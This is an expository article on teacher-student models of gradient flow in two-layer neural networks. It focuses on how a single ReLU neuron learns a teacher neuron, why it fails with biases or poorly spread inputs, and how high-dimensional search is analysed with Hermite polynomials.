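# Teacher-student models of gradient flow in two-layer neural networks, and what training one neuron reveals about the whole

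## What is a teacher-student setup, and what does gradient flow do in it?

A teacher-student setup is a simplified model of learning in neural networks. One network, the teacher, has fixed weights and supplies a label for every input. A training algorithm adjusts the weights of a second network, the student, to bring its outputs closer to those labels. Because the researcher picks the teacher, they know the right answer from the start and can measure how far the student is from it at any point in training. (Engineers also use the terms "teacher" and "student" in distillation, a separate, practical technique in which a large trained model supplies labels for a smaller one.) In theoretical work, the teacher is usually a small network with weights chosen by hand or at random, and the aim is to write down exact equations for the student's training. Researchers can then use those equations to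 study when a single neuron in the student trains as it would without the others.

The setup comes from statistical physics. Krzakala, in *Statistical Physics of Neural Nets*, traces it to papers by Carnevali and Patarnello (1987), Tishby, Levin and Solla (1989) and Gardner and Derrida (1989). Loureiro (2022), in *Notes on one-pass SGD for ACDL 2022*, credits the terminology to Elisabeth Gardner. In the simplest version, which *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* describes briefly, both teacher and student were perceptrons, single neurons that output only the sign of a weighted sum. In 1995 Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, solved the training equations for two-layer networks with any number of hidden neurons. According to Krzakala, physicists did little work on artificial networks after 2000 and returned in large numbers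 once deep learning had taken off.

### The two networks

A two-layer network takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and computes

f(x) = Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x),  j = 1, …, K.

Each term in the sum is one neuron. It takes the inner product w_j·x of the input with its weight vector w_j, also a list of d numbers, applies a fixed function σ, called the activation, and multiplies the result by an output weight a_j. Most of the theory uses one of three activations. ReLU is max(0, z), which is zero for negative z and linear for positive z. The error function erf(z/√2) is a smooth S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The quadratic activation is z², which gives the same output for w_j and −w_j. A sum of quadratic neurons is a quadratic form in x, and many different sets of weight vectors can produce the same form. A quadratic student can therefore reproduce its teacher's output exactly even if none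 of its neurons matches a teacher neuron.

The teacher f* has the same form, with M neurons, weight vectors v_n and output weights b_n. Many papers set every output weight in both networks to 1 and train only the w_j; physicists call the result a soft committee machine. The d input coordinates are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The quantity to minimise is the population loss,

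L = ½ E[(f(x) − f*(x))²],

where E is the average over all possible inputs, so L measures how well the student generalises and not how well it fits some sample. If the teacher's labels carry random noise, the noise adds a constant to L and has no effect on its gradient.

### Gradient flow, and the algorithms it stands in for

Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving the weights a short distance against the gradient, again and again: w ← w − η∇L, where η is the learning rate. As η shrinks, and the number of steps grows to compensate, the jagged path settles onto a smooth curve that solves

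dw/dt = −∇L(w).

This differential equation is gradient flow. Loureiro also describes gradient descent as the Euler method, the simplest numerical scheme for a differential equation, applied to gradient flow, with step k corresponding to time t = kη. Gradient flow is easier to reason about because the starting weights determine the whole path, and the loss can never rise along it, since dL/dt = −‖∇L‖².

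Nobody can compute the population loss outside a model like this one, so practical training minimises the average error on n examples. At the first step, the gradient on these examples is an unbiased estimate of the population gradient. From the second step on it is biased, because the weights now depend on the same examples. Population gradient flow leaves out memorisation, in which a network trained on a fixed set of examples reaches zero error on them but still does badly on new inputs.

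One-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD) comes much closer to it. This algorithm draws a new example for every step, so each step is the population gradient step plus noise that averages to zero. For that reason, *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (2022) treats one-pass SGD as descent on the population loss itself. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, call one-pass training only an approximation for image classification, where training goes over the same pictures many times, but close to current practice for large language models, which see most of their text once or twice.

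Although the gradient noise in SGD averages to zero, its square can still affect training in high dimension. Suppose each step has size η/d. If η stays fixed as d grows, the equations for the student's weights keep a term proportional to η² that is absent from gradient flow. Loureiro describes this term's effect as a repulsion that works against alignment with the teacher. With noisy labels, it leaves the student's error above the best achievable value by an amount proportional to the label noise and to the learning rate. If η shrinks as d grows, the extra term vanishes and one-pass SGD follows gradient flow. In Loureiro's simulations, with eight student neurons, four teacher neurons and η falling as 1/√d, the excess error fell at roughly the same rate. If η instead grows too quickly with d, the noise prevents the student from learning anything.

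Gradient flow is the small-step limit of one-pass SGD, which uses one example per step. The step size must be smaller than about 1/d, so a unit of gradient-flow time requires at least on the order of d examples.

### The equation for one neuron

The gradient of the loss with respect to one neuron's weights follows from the chain rule. A small change in w_j changes the network's output at the rate a_j σ'(w_j·x) x, where σ' is the slope of the activation. Multiplying by the error f − f*, averaging over inputs and flipping the sign gives dw_j/dt. Writing f out as a sum over neurons then yields

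dw_j/dt = a_j E[f* σ'(w_j·x) x] − Σ_l a_j a_l E[σ(w_l·x) σ'(w_j·x) x].

The first part, the teacher term, involves only neuron j and the teacher. It moves the neuron to increase the correlation between the neuron's contribution and the labels. In the sum, the entry with l = j is the neuron's effect on itself, which, for the activations above, limits how large its weights grow. The entries with l ≠ j make up the interaction term, through which the other student neurons affect neuron j.

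For ReLU neurons with output weights of 1, every average in the equation has a closed form. Write θ_jn for the angle between w_j and v_n, γ_jl for the angle between w_j and w_l, and u_j for the vector of length one in the direction of w_j. Then

- teacher term: (1/2π) Σ_n [(π − θ_jn) v_n + ‖v_n‖ sin θ_jn u_j]
- effect on itself: −½ w_j
- interaction term: −(1/2π) Σ_{l≠j} [(π − γ_jl) w_l + ‖w_l‖ sin γ_jl u_j]

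The teacher term lengthens w_j and pulls it towards each teacher neuron, while the self-term shrinks it. The interaction term has the same form as the teacher term but the opposite sign, so the other student neurons act on w_j like teacher neurons that repel it. For two student and two teacher neurons, *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets the sum of the three terms to zero and solves the resulting equations to find every resting point of training.

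This symmetry between teachers and fellow students holds for any activation. Group the teacher term with the interaction term and the equation becomes that of a single neuron training alone on the target

h_j(x) = f*(x) − Σ_{l≠j} a_l σ(w_l·x),

which is whatever part of the labels the other neurons have not yet accounted for. There is no approximation in this. The difficulty is that h_j changes as the other neurons train, and they change in response to neuron j.

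There are two ways to cut that loop and study a neuron in isolation. One is to drop the interaction term, so that the target is simply f*. The other is to replace the interaction term with a given function, either fixed or changing over time in a known way, so that the neuron trains against a background it cannot influence. The second is the natural choice for very wide networks in the mean-field limit, where no single neuron has much effect on the total output. Some papers also drop the self-term. Li and colleagues do this in a warm-up analysis of the correlation loss, which keeps only the teacher term. Nothing in this loss stops the weights from growing, so they restrict the weights to length one when they look for its minimum.

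### Why the loss depends only on overlaps

A student with three neurons and 784 inputs has 2,352 trainable weights, but for Gaussian inputs, fifteen numbers are enough to compute its loss against a three-neuron teacher.

To see why, expand the square in L. Every term is then an average of a product of two activations, such as E[σ(w_j·x) σ(v_n·x)]. The input enters only through the two numbers w_j·x and v_n·x. Weighted sums of Gaussian variables are jointly Gaussian, and a Gaussian distribution with mean zero has no features beyond its variances and covariances. Here those are inner products: the variance of w_j·x is w_j·w_j, and its covariance with v_n·x is w_j·v_n. So the average is some function of three inner products, and the loss as a whole depends on the weights only through

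R_jn = w_j·v_n,  Q_jl = w_j·w_l,  T_nm = v_n·v_m.

These are the overlaps between student and teacher neurons (R), between student neurons (Q), and between teacher neurons. The overlaps between teacher neurons never change. With three neurons on each side, there are nine values of R and six distinct values of Q, fifteen in total. If the output weights are also trained, the list includes them too.

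The function has an explicit formula for each of the three common activations. In the table, p and q are any two weight vectors and θ is the angle between them.

| Activation | E[σ(p·x) σ(q·x)] |
| --- | --- |
| erf(z/√2) | (2/π) arcsin( p·q / √((1 + ‖p‖²)(1 + ‖q‖²)) ) |
| ReLU | ‖p‖ ‖q‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π |
| z² | ‖p‖² ‖q‖² + 2(p·q)² |

For example, a teacher might have three erf neurons whose weight vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. A student with all its weights at zero outputs zero for every input, and the first row gives a loss of (1/π) · 3 · arcsin(½) = 0.5.

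The same argument applies to the training equation. Taking its inner product with v_n or w_l leaves averages that again depend only on overlaps, and Saad and Solla used this to derive a closed set of differential equations for the overlaps. These equations are exact in any dimension for population gradient flow, but only as d goes to infinity for one-pass SGD. The saving also depends on the networks being narrow. Zhou and colleagues study networks whose width grows in proportion to d, where the number of overlaps diverges, and they track the distribution of the overlaps instead of individual values.

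### Saddles, local minima and plateaus

Gradient flow stops only at stationary points, where the gradient is zero. A local minimum is a stationary point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. It is spurious if its loss is above the lowest achievable value, and a student that reaches a spurious minimum stays there. A saddle is a stationary point where moving the weights in at least one direction lowers the loss.

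Saddles are hard to avoid in this setting because the student's neurons are interchangeable. When K = M, there are M! equally good solutions, one for each way of pairing student neurons with teacher neurons, and between these solutions are configurations in which all the student neurons are alike. Two neurons with equal weights and equal output weights obey the same training equation, so neurons that start identical stay identical throughout training.

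The kind of stationary point a student encounters depends on the model. For two ReLU students and two ReLU teachers at an angle of at most 90°, Li and colleagues prove that every stationary point with both student weights non-zero is either a global minimum or a saddle. Larger ReLU networks can have spurious local minima, which *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) sorts into families by how many student neurons point against the teacher vectors.

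A plateau is a long stretch of training in which the loss hardly falls, usually because the weights are near a saddle. Suppose the student network starts at a small distance δ from the saddle along a descending direction. The distance grows like δe^{λt}, where λ measures how sharply the loss curves downwards, so it becomes noticeable after a time of about (1/λ) ln(1/δ). In Saad and Solla's three-neuron example, for small learning rates, the loss stays at 0.0203, about 4% of its value of 0.5 at zero weights, while all three student neurons have the same overlap with all three teacher neurons. It then drops towards zero as each student neuron aligns with a different teacher neuron. The weights can therefore change steadily while the loss looks flat. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) finds the same for quadratic neurons. The lengths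 of the weight vectors settle first, and during the plateau that follows each overlap grows independently, at a rate proportional to its own size, until the overlaps are large enough to affect the loss noticeably.

### What the teacher makes possible, and what it leaves out

The most obvious advantage of a teacher is a known optimum. If the student has the teacher's activation and at least as many neurons, some setting of its weights brings the loss to exactly zero, and theorists call the problem realisable. If a student trained by population gradient flow on a realisable problem stops short of zero loss, the cause is the training dynamics rather than noise or a lack of capacity or data. It is very hard to isolate the cause in this way for a network trained on photographs.

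A teacher also makes it possible to calculate the error a student typically makes. Classical learning theory instead bounds the error in the worst case. Krzakala points out that this is pessimistic, because in the worst case the labels are random and there is no rule to find. A teacher supplies a rule. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, add that a teacher gives over-parameterisation a plain meaning: the student has more neurons than the teacher. They prefer this to the usual comparison of parameters with training examples, which they consider poorly justified for non-linear functions.

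A researcher can also adjust the difficulty by adding teacher neurons, changing the angles between them or raising the input dimension. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) systematically varies the teacher's size, the input dimension and the distribution of teacher weights, and records which minima students reach.

The data in this setup are nothing like real data. Independent Gaussian coordinates have no edges, objects or grammar, and only the teacher's weights distinguish one direction in input space from another. A two-layer network also cannot build features out of other features, and its output weights are fixed here, whereas real networks learn them. Zhou and colleagues leave trained output weights and depth to future work. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015) acknowledge in *Statistical physics of inference* that their approach does not cover problems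 where one has data and no idea what system produced them, which is the ordinary situation in machine learning. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare solvable models to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, simple cases that gave physicists intuition for much else. But they concede that each non-linear toy model captures only part of the learning process, and that no common framework connects these models.

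Sometimes no small network can produce the labels. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, treated such unrealisable rules alongside realisable ones. Saad and Solla worked out that when the student has fewer neurons than the teacher, the remaining error is proportional to the number of missing neurons. This mismatch is mild because the missing neurons are of the same type as the student's. The function that assigns the right caption to a photograph is probably not a two-layer network with a few more neurons than the student.

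## How does one neuron learn another, and when does it fail?

The smallest teacher-student problem has one teacher neuron and one student neuron. With no other student neurons, the interaction term is zero, so any failure comes from the neuron itself or its inputs. When both neurons are ReLUs and the inputs are Gaussian, the training equation has an exact solution, and the student converges to the teacher from almost every initialization. Training can fail with other input distributions or when the neuron has a bias, usually because a ReLU neuron receives no gradient from inputs on which its output is zero.

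### Length and angle

Let w be the student and v the teacher, with v of length one and both output weights fixed at 1. Write r for the length of w and θ for the angle between w and v. With a single teacher neuron, the closed-form ReLU terms given earlier add up to

dw/dt = −w/2 + (1/2π) [sin θ · w/‖w‖ + (π − θ) v].

All three terms lie in the plane containing w and v, so w stays in that plane throughout training. Two numbers, r and θ, therefore fully describe training, however many inputs the neuron has.

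The equation for r is the inner product of dw/dt with the unit vector w/‖w‖:

dr/dt = −r/2 + (1/2π) [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ].

For θ, only the part of dw/dt at right angles to w matters. The first two terms point along w and contribute nothing. The part of v at right angles to w has length sin θ, and a sideways speed s turns a vector of length r at the rate s/r. Hence

dθ/dt = −(π − θ) sin θ / (2πr).

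The right-hand side is negative for every angle strictly between 0° and 180°, so the angle always falls. The factor 1/r makes small neurons turn quickly, before they grow. At 90°, a neuron of norm 0.001 turns at 250 radians per unit of time, while its norm grows at only 0.16 per unit of time.

The two equations also combine neatly. In the time derivative of the logarithm of r sin θ/(π − θ), everything cancels except −1/2, which gives

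r sin θ/(π − θ) = C e^{−t/2},

where C is the value at the start. Substituting this into the angle equation removes r, and the solution is

cot θ(t) = cot θ(0) + (e^{t/2} − 1)/(πC).

The right-hand side grows without limit, so θ goes to zero, and the formula before it then implies that r goes to 1. The one exception is a student that starts exactly opposite the teacher, which has probability zero under a random start. In that case the angle stays at 180° and the student's norm decays to zero.

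### A worked trajectory

Two random directions in high dimension are nearly perpendicular. With 784 inputs, the angle between them is usually within about 4° of 90°. So a typical small initialization has θ = 90° and, say, r = 0.001, which makes C = 0.001/(π/2), or about 0.00064.

While r is well below 1, little time has passed and e^{−t/2} is close to 1, so r sin θ/(π − θ) stays nearly constant. When r reaches 0.1, sin θ/(π − θ) is about 0.0064, so θ is about 0.02 radians, or 1.1°. The exact solution, which includes the slow decay of e^{−t/2}, gives 1.0°.

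| Time | Angle | Norm | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90° | 0.001 | 0.250 |
| 0.004 | 45° | 0.0021 | 0.249 |
| 0.023 | 10° | 0.011 | 0.245 |
| 0.21 | 1.0° | 0.1 | 0.203 |
| 1.4 | 0.1° | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| 9.2 | 0.001° | 0.99 | 0.00003 |

A student that starts small is within 10° of the teacher by the time the loss has fallen by only 2%. Nearly all of the fall in loss comes afterwards, as the neuron grows longer in nearly the same direction. A student that starts at 90° with norm 1 first shrinks to a norm of about 0.70 and takes a time of 5.0 to come within 10°, over 200 times as long as the small one.

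ReLU is a favourable case because, when the student's weight vector is perpendicular to the teacher's, gradient flow still moves it strongly towards the teacher's. With some other activations, this initial movement almost vanishes in high dimension.

How quickly the neuron turns also depends on its output weight, here fixed at 1. In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Wang (2026) analyses the case where gradient flow trains the output weight a as well. The turning rate is then proportional to a/‖w‖, and a² − ‖w‖² stays constant during training. Two students can start with the same function and the same angle but split their size differently between a and w. If a² exceeds ‖w‖² by a large amount D, the time to reach a given alignment is proportional to 1/D. If ‖w‖² exceeds a² by D, the time is proportional to D, which is longer by a factor of order D². The second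 student first adjusts the size of its output while its direction barely changes, and turns later. Both converge to the teacher. The result that small neurons turn first therefore applies to small input weights paired with a larger output weight, and small initialisation in general does not guarantee it.

### From half of all starts to nearly all

Tian (2017), in *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*, derived the gradient in closed form and used it to prove convergence when the student starts closer to the teacher than the origin is, that is, when ‖w − v‖ < ‖v‖. The student's distance to the teacher then falls steadily to zero.

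These starts fill a ball around v whose surface passes through the origin. If v is unknown and w is drawn from a ball around the origin with radius γ‖v‖, for some γ above 1, then w lands in the ball around v with probability at most γ^{−d}, which is tiny in high dimension. Very close to the origin, though, the surface of the ball around v is nearly flat, and about half of all small starts fall inside that ball. Tian accordingly guarantees success with probability at least (1 − ε)/2 when the starting norm is at most ε√(2π/(d+1)) times the teacher's.

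The exact solution shows that gradient flow from the other half of the starting points also reaches the teacher. Tian's proof does not cover these points because it cannot rule out a path through the origin. The gradient is discontinuous there because its limit as w shrinks to zero depends on the direction of approach.

Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*, point out that some later proofs avoided this problem by starting at exactly zero and setting the slope of ReLU there to a positive number. With Gaussian inputs, the first gradient step is then in the teacher's direction. This works only with that starting point and that choice of slope. Yehudai and Shamir wanted results for ordinary random starts, activations other than ReLU, and inputs that need not be Gaussian.

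### Why the inputs have to be spread out

They first show that some condition on the inputs is unavoidable. Their counterexample has d equally likely inputs. Input i is zero except in coordinate i, where it is b_i, either 1 or −1. The teacher has weights v_i = b_i/√d, so it is active on every input and always outputs 1/√d. The student's starting weights are independent, as in most standard schemes. They choose the signs b_i so that the student is initially active on each input with probability at most one half. If the starting weights are symmetric around zero, any signs work.

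No two inputs share a non-zero coordinate, so only input i can change w_i. If the student is inactive on input i at the start, the slope of ReLU is zero there and w_i receives no gradient. The student therefore stays inactive on that input throughout training. Each such input permanently contributes 1/(2d²) to the loss.

With high probability, at least a quarter of the inputs are in this state at the start, which keeps the loss at least 1/(8d) above its optimum of zero. A neuron that outputs zero everywhere has a loss of 1/(2d), so the trained student's loss is at least a quarter of that. Yehudai and Shamir give the probability of failure as at least 1 − exp(−d/4), but Hoeffding's inequality, which they use in the proof, yields 1 − exp(−d/8). With 100 inputs, this slightly weaker bound still puts the chance of avoiding failure below one in 200,000. The result holds for gradient flow, gradient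 descent and SGD, so smaller steps or noisier gradients do not help.

Gaussian inputs avoid this trap because they cover every direction. Unless the student points exactly away from the teacher, both neurons are active on some region of inputs, and those inputs pull the student in a useful direction.

The activation must also meet a condition. Yehudai and Shamir cite an earlier result that, with a periodic activation and Gaussian inputs, the gradient at any fixed w hardly depends on the teacher. Its variance across random teachers is exponentially small in d, so a tiny amount of noise hides the teacher's direction. They therefore assume that the activation never decreases. If its slope also stays above some positive number, gradient descent converges exponentially fast from any start under very mild conditions on the inputs. Leaky ReLU qualifies because it keeps a small slope for negative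 values. Activations with a flat part are harder, and these include ReLU, which is flat for all negative values.

### Convergence without Gaussian inputs

For the positive results, Yehudai and Shamir assume that the inputs are spread out. When the inputs are projected onto the plane that contains w and v, their density must be at least some β > 0 within some radius α of the origin, and this must hold for every such plane. They also assume that the activation never decreases and has slope at least γ > 0 between 0 and 2α. ReLU satisfies this with γ = 1.

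Their main step is to show that the student moves towards the teacher. The speed at which half the squared distance ‖w − v‖² falls is

E[(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x)) · σ'(w·x) · (w·x − v·x)].

Because σ never decreases, the first and last factors never have opposite signs, and the slope in the middle is never negative. So no input pushes the student away on balance, and it is enough to find some inputs that bring it closer. The inputs on which both neurons are active do so. In the plane of w and v they form a wedge with opening angle π − θ, and the spread condition guarantees enough of them. For ‖w‖ ≤ 2 and θ ≤ π − δ, the resulting bound on the average above is

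(α⁴βγ²/8√2) · sin³(δ/4) · ‖w − v‖².

It vanishes as θ approaches 180°, where the wedge closes.

A student that starts within distance 1 of the teacher therefore stays within that distance, and its squared distance falls at least as fast as e^{−λt}, with λ = α⁴βγ²/210. If the starting weights are Gaussian with standard deviation τ ≤ 1/(d√2), the student starts within that distance with probability at least ½ − τd/4 − 1.2^{−d}. The one half also appears in Tian's result, but this bound covers a much larger class of inputs and activations. Yehudai and Shamir also prove versions for gradient descent and SGD with sufficiently small steps.

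The guarantee greatly underestimates the speed of convergence. For Gaussian inputs, the best choice of α gives a λ of about 0.0016, but in the exact solution the squared distance eventually falls like e^{−t}, about 600 times faster.

To raise the probability of success from one half to nearly 1, they restrict the activation to ReLU and the inputs to spherically symmetric distributions, which look the same after any rotation. They prove that the angle between student and teacher then never increases, as in the Gaussian case, and that the student's norm cannot fall when it is below a threshold that depends on the angle. The student therefore stays away from the origin and from the direction opposite the teacher. It converges exponentially fast from any non-zero start with norm at most 2 that does not point exactly away from the teacher. Gaussian starting weights with variance 1/d meet these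 conditions with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast in d, because a random direction is very unlikely to be far from 90° to the teacher.

### When the angle grows

For other well-behaved inputs, the angle can rise before it falls. Yehudai and Shamir showed this in a simulation with two input coordinates. They kept the variance of the Gaussian at 1 but moved its mean to (0, 1). The teacher was at (1, 0), and the student started at (−1, 1), (−1, 0.5) and (−1, 0). The angle first increased, but the student eventually reached the teacher. Together, the paths seemed to pass through every angle, so a proof cannot simply pick a safe range of angles and show that the student stays inside it.

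The self-term explains the increase. With mean-zero Gaussian inputs, it equals −w/2, which shortens the student without turning it. With the mean at (0, 1), the second input coordinate is larger on average, so the self-term acts more strongly on the second weight. At the start (−1, 1), it shrinks the second weight about 2.6 times as fast as the first. This tilts the student towards (−1, 0), directly opposite the teacher, and the teacher term is too weak at that point to cancel the tilt.

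Real inputs rarely have mean zero unless someone has centred them, so this case is more ordinary than the counterexample with isolated points. It is also milder, because the student still converged from all three starts and only the method of proof failed. Yehudai and Shamir left a high-probability guarantee for such inputs as an open problem.

### Why a bias makes the problem harder

Neurons in practice usually have a bias, a trainable number b added before the activation, so that the output is max(0, w·x + b). Formally, this is a tiny change, because a bias is one more weight attached to an input that always equals 1. But the theorems above no longer apply, because that input is not spread out. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent*, show that the bias does make learning harder.

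The bias moves the boundary between active and inactive inputs to a distance of |b|/‖w‖ from the origin. If b is negative and the inputs have bounded length, the boundary can lie beyond all of them. The neuron then outputs zero on every input and receives no gradient, so its weights and bias stop changing. Practitioners call such a neuron dead. Without a bias, this cannot happen for spread-out inputs, because the boundary passes through the origin and leaves some inputs on each side.

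Vardi and colleagues give two examples in which the inputs are uniform over a ball, a distribution on which the bias-free neuron succeeds with probability 1. In one, the ball has a small radius ε, and each starting weight, including the bias, is uniform between −1 and 1. With probability above ½ − ε√d, the bias is negative enough to make the student inactive on the entire ball, so its weights never change.

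Setting the starting bias to zero, as standard software often does, prevents that failure but not the other. Suppose the teacher has a large negative bias, so that it is active only on a thin cap at the edge of the ball. With probability close to one half, a randomly oriented student is inactive on the whole cap. The label is then zero wherever the student is active, so the gradient contains no information about the teacher's direction. The student shrinks its output towards zero and ends in a local minimum.

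That second failure adds little loss when the inputs are uniform, because the cap contains so few of them that a constant output of zero is almost perfect. Vardi and colleagues therefore alter the distribution to place half of the inputs in a similar cap. The same argument applies, but the student is now wrong on half of the inputs, so the remaining loss can be large.

They also find every stationary point for inputs that fill a bounded region with density above some minimum. These points are the teacher, the origin, and all settings at which the student outputs zero on every input. Without a bias, the origin is the only bad stationary point, but with a bias there is a cone of them with positive volume, so a random start can land inside it. For Gaussian inputs, which have no maximum length, the gradient in most of this region is exponentially small instead of zero, a difference that hardly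 matters at finite precision.

All the bad stationary points have the same loss, that of a neuron that always outputs zero. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so a student that starts even slightly below this value can never reach them. Vardi and colleagues prove that such a student converges to the teacher exponentially fast, and they extend the result to gradient descent with small steps.

Small random weights and a zero bias usually give such a start. Compared with a constant output of zero, the student's correlation with the labels lowers the loss by an amount proportional to ‖w‖, while the size of its output raises the loss by an amount proportional to ‖w‖². The reduction is larger when the weights are small enough. In the bias-free Gaussian case, a student at right angles to the teacher has a loss below the threshold whenever its norm is less than 2/π, or about 0.64. With a bias,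 the argument also requires that the teacher's bias is not too negative. The probability of a good start then approaches 1 exponentially fast in d.

This argument uses only the loss, so it holds whether the angle rises or falls during training. Vardi and colleagues note that it also applies to neurons without a bias, and it raises the earlier guarantee for inputs without spherical symmetry from about one half to nearly 1. It can cover Gaussian inputs with a non-zero mean, for example, if the student starts near zero.

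A bias can also push a neuron to the opposite extreme, where it is active on every input and acts as a linear function. In January 2026, Liu's *Training dynamics of A Single ReLU Neuron* simulated both extremes with a single input between −1 and 1 and the teacher max(0, x). The student also has a trainable output weight and a second bias, added to its output. When the first bias starts below −1, the neuron is dead, and the mean squared error stays near 0.1, the error of the best constant. When the first bias starts above 1, the neuron is always active, and the error stays near 0.02, the error of the best straight line.

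A neuron can also reach these states after a reasonable start. With the output bias at −1.1, Liu's student learned the teacher exactly. At −1.2, training moved the kink (the point where the neuron switches on) out of the range of the data, and the student ended as a straight line. In another test, training succeeded with a learning rate of 0.2 but killed the neuron with a rate of 0.4. Liu trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight, so the exact thresholds do not carry over to gradient flow. A neuron with SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is not completely flat for negative values, eventually recovered in these tests, but only after staying near a saddle for a very long time.

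The problem also occurs with several input dimensions. In simulations for *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, students that started far from a one-neuron teacher again ended with their kink outside the data.

### Noisy labels

Random label noise doesn't change the population gradient, so the gradient-flow results above still hold. The noise does affect one-pass SGD. *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (2026) gives an exact solution for a linear neuron, which has no inactive region, when labels are noisy and inputs have unequal variances. A rotation reduces correlated Gaussian inputs to the same case. Part of the spread condition still applies, because a weight whose input has zero variance never moves.

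A harder version allows arbitrary errors in the labels, including errors that depend on the input, so there may be no ReLU neuron that fits the labels exactly. Let OPT be the lowest loss that any ReLU neuron can reach, and let v now be the neuron that reaches it. The label errors add a term to the training equation. For standard Gaussian inputs without a bias, the size of this term is at most √(2·OPT), wherever the student is. The pull towards v is roughly proportional to the distance from v, as in Yehudai and Shamir's bound. So the student approaches v until the two are comparable in size, at a distance of order √OPT. Since the loss grows with the square of the distance, the final loss should be of order OPT.

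It took some time to prove this figure. Frei, Cao and Gu (2020) showed in *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent* that gradient descent from zero reaches a loss of order √OPT for bounded inputs. This is a much weaker guarantee when OPT is small. If the best neuron has a loss of 0.0001, the bound allows a loss of around 0.01. For Gaussian inputs, their bound also grows with the dimension.

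Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *Agnostic Learning of General ReLU Activation Using Gradient Descent*, removed both weaknesses and allowed a bias of limited size. For Gaussian inputs and a random start, gradient descent reaches a loss of at most a constant times OPT, plus any chosen ε, in a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε. The guarantee holds only with some constant probability, and for some step that is not necessarily the last. In practice, one would choose the step with the lowest loss on a separate sample. The paper also extends the result to other inputs that satisfy conditions similar to the spread condition.

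Closing the remaining gap, from a constant times OPT to OPT itself, is computationally hard even with Gaussian inputs, as *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) recounts, so recent work has turned to other aspects of the problem. That paper studies a learner that can choose which inputs to have labelled. This helps most when the teacher has a large negative bias and gives a non-zero label to only a small fraction p of inputs. Without noise, the learner can search at random for one non-zero label and then ask for labels of nearby inputs, which takes about 1/p + d labels, whereas random examples alone would need roughly d/p. Most random examples fall on the flat part of the teacher's ReLU, and their zero labels give very little information about v.

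In another variation, the data come from several groups with different input distributions, and the goal is to do well on the worst group. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) presents an algorithm for this problem that tolerates arbitrary label errors. The squared distance between the neuron it finds and the target neuron is at most a constant times the best achievable error, plus ε. Because the algorithm was designed specifically for this problem, its success is not evidence that ordinary gradient descent would do as well.

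### A fixed set of examples

Inactivity is sometimes harmless. In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) train one ReLU neuron on n fixed examples. The input dimension is much larger than n, and at least of order n² when the inputs are uncorrelated and the labels are similar in size. The labels are arbitrary and need not come from a teacher.

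In such high dimension, random inputs are nearly at right angles to each other, similar to the isolated points in the counterexample. Under conditions that keep the positively labelled examples active, the neuron eventually fits all of them exactly. The negatively labelled examples soon become inactive and stay so. The neuron then outputs zero on them, which is the best it can do because a ReLU neuron cannot output a negative number. Many weight vectors achieve this minimum training error. Lai and colleagues prove that gradient descent ends close to the shortest of them but not exactly at it, with a distance of order √(n/d) for uncorrelated inputs.

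A single neuron that is inactive on a positively labelled example may never fit it, but in a network another neuron can. For nearly orthogonal data, *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) proves that the loss keeps falling as long as each example has at least one active neuron. If an example starts with an active neuron whose output weight has the right sign, at least one neuron stays active on it throughout training. With enough neurons, a random initialization very probably gives every example such a neuron. However, when the teacher is a single neuron, Xu and Du (2023) show in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* that the extra neurons make convergence far slower.

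## How long does a neuron take to find its direction in high dimensions?

A ReLU neuron with small starting weights turns towards its teacher almost at once. With other activations, the neuron can keep pointing in a nearly random direction for a very long time, and this delay grows with the number of inputs, d.

To study the search for a direction by itself, we make the student w and the teacher v unit vectors with the same activation σ, and let training only rotate w. The overlap m = w·v is then the cosine of the angle between them. If w starts in a random direction, the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1 and have equal averages by symmetry. Since m is the coordinate of w along v, m² averages 1/d, and m is typically about 1/√d in size. With 10,000 inputs, that is 0.01, which puts w about 0.6° from perpendicular to v. The chance of starting with an overlap as large as 0.5 shrinks exponentially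 with d, so in high dimensions nearly every run starts near m = 0.

### Hermite polynomials and the information exponent

For Gaussian inputs, w·x and v·x are two standard normal variables with correlation m. Hermite polynomials are the natural building blocks for functions of such variables. The first few, in normalised form, are

- h₀ = 1
- h₁ = z
- h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2
- h₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6
- h₄ = (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24

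For a standard normal Z, the average of h_i(Z) h_j(Z) is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Any activation with a finite mean square is therefore a sum σ = Σ_j c_j h_j, with coefficients c_j = E[σ(Z) h_j(Z)]. Moreover, if Z and Z' are standard normal with correlation m, the average of h_i(Z) h_j(Z') is m^j when i = j and 0 otherwise. All the cross terms in the loss vanish, which leaves

L = Σ_j c_j² (1 − m^j).

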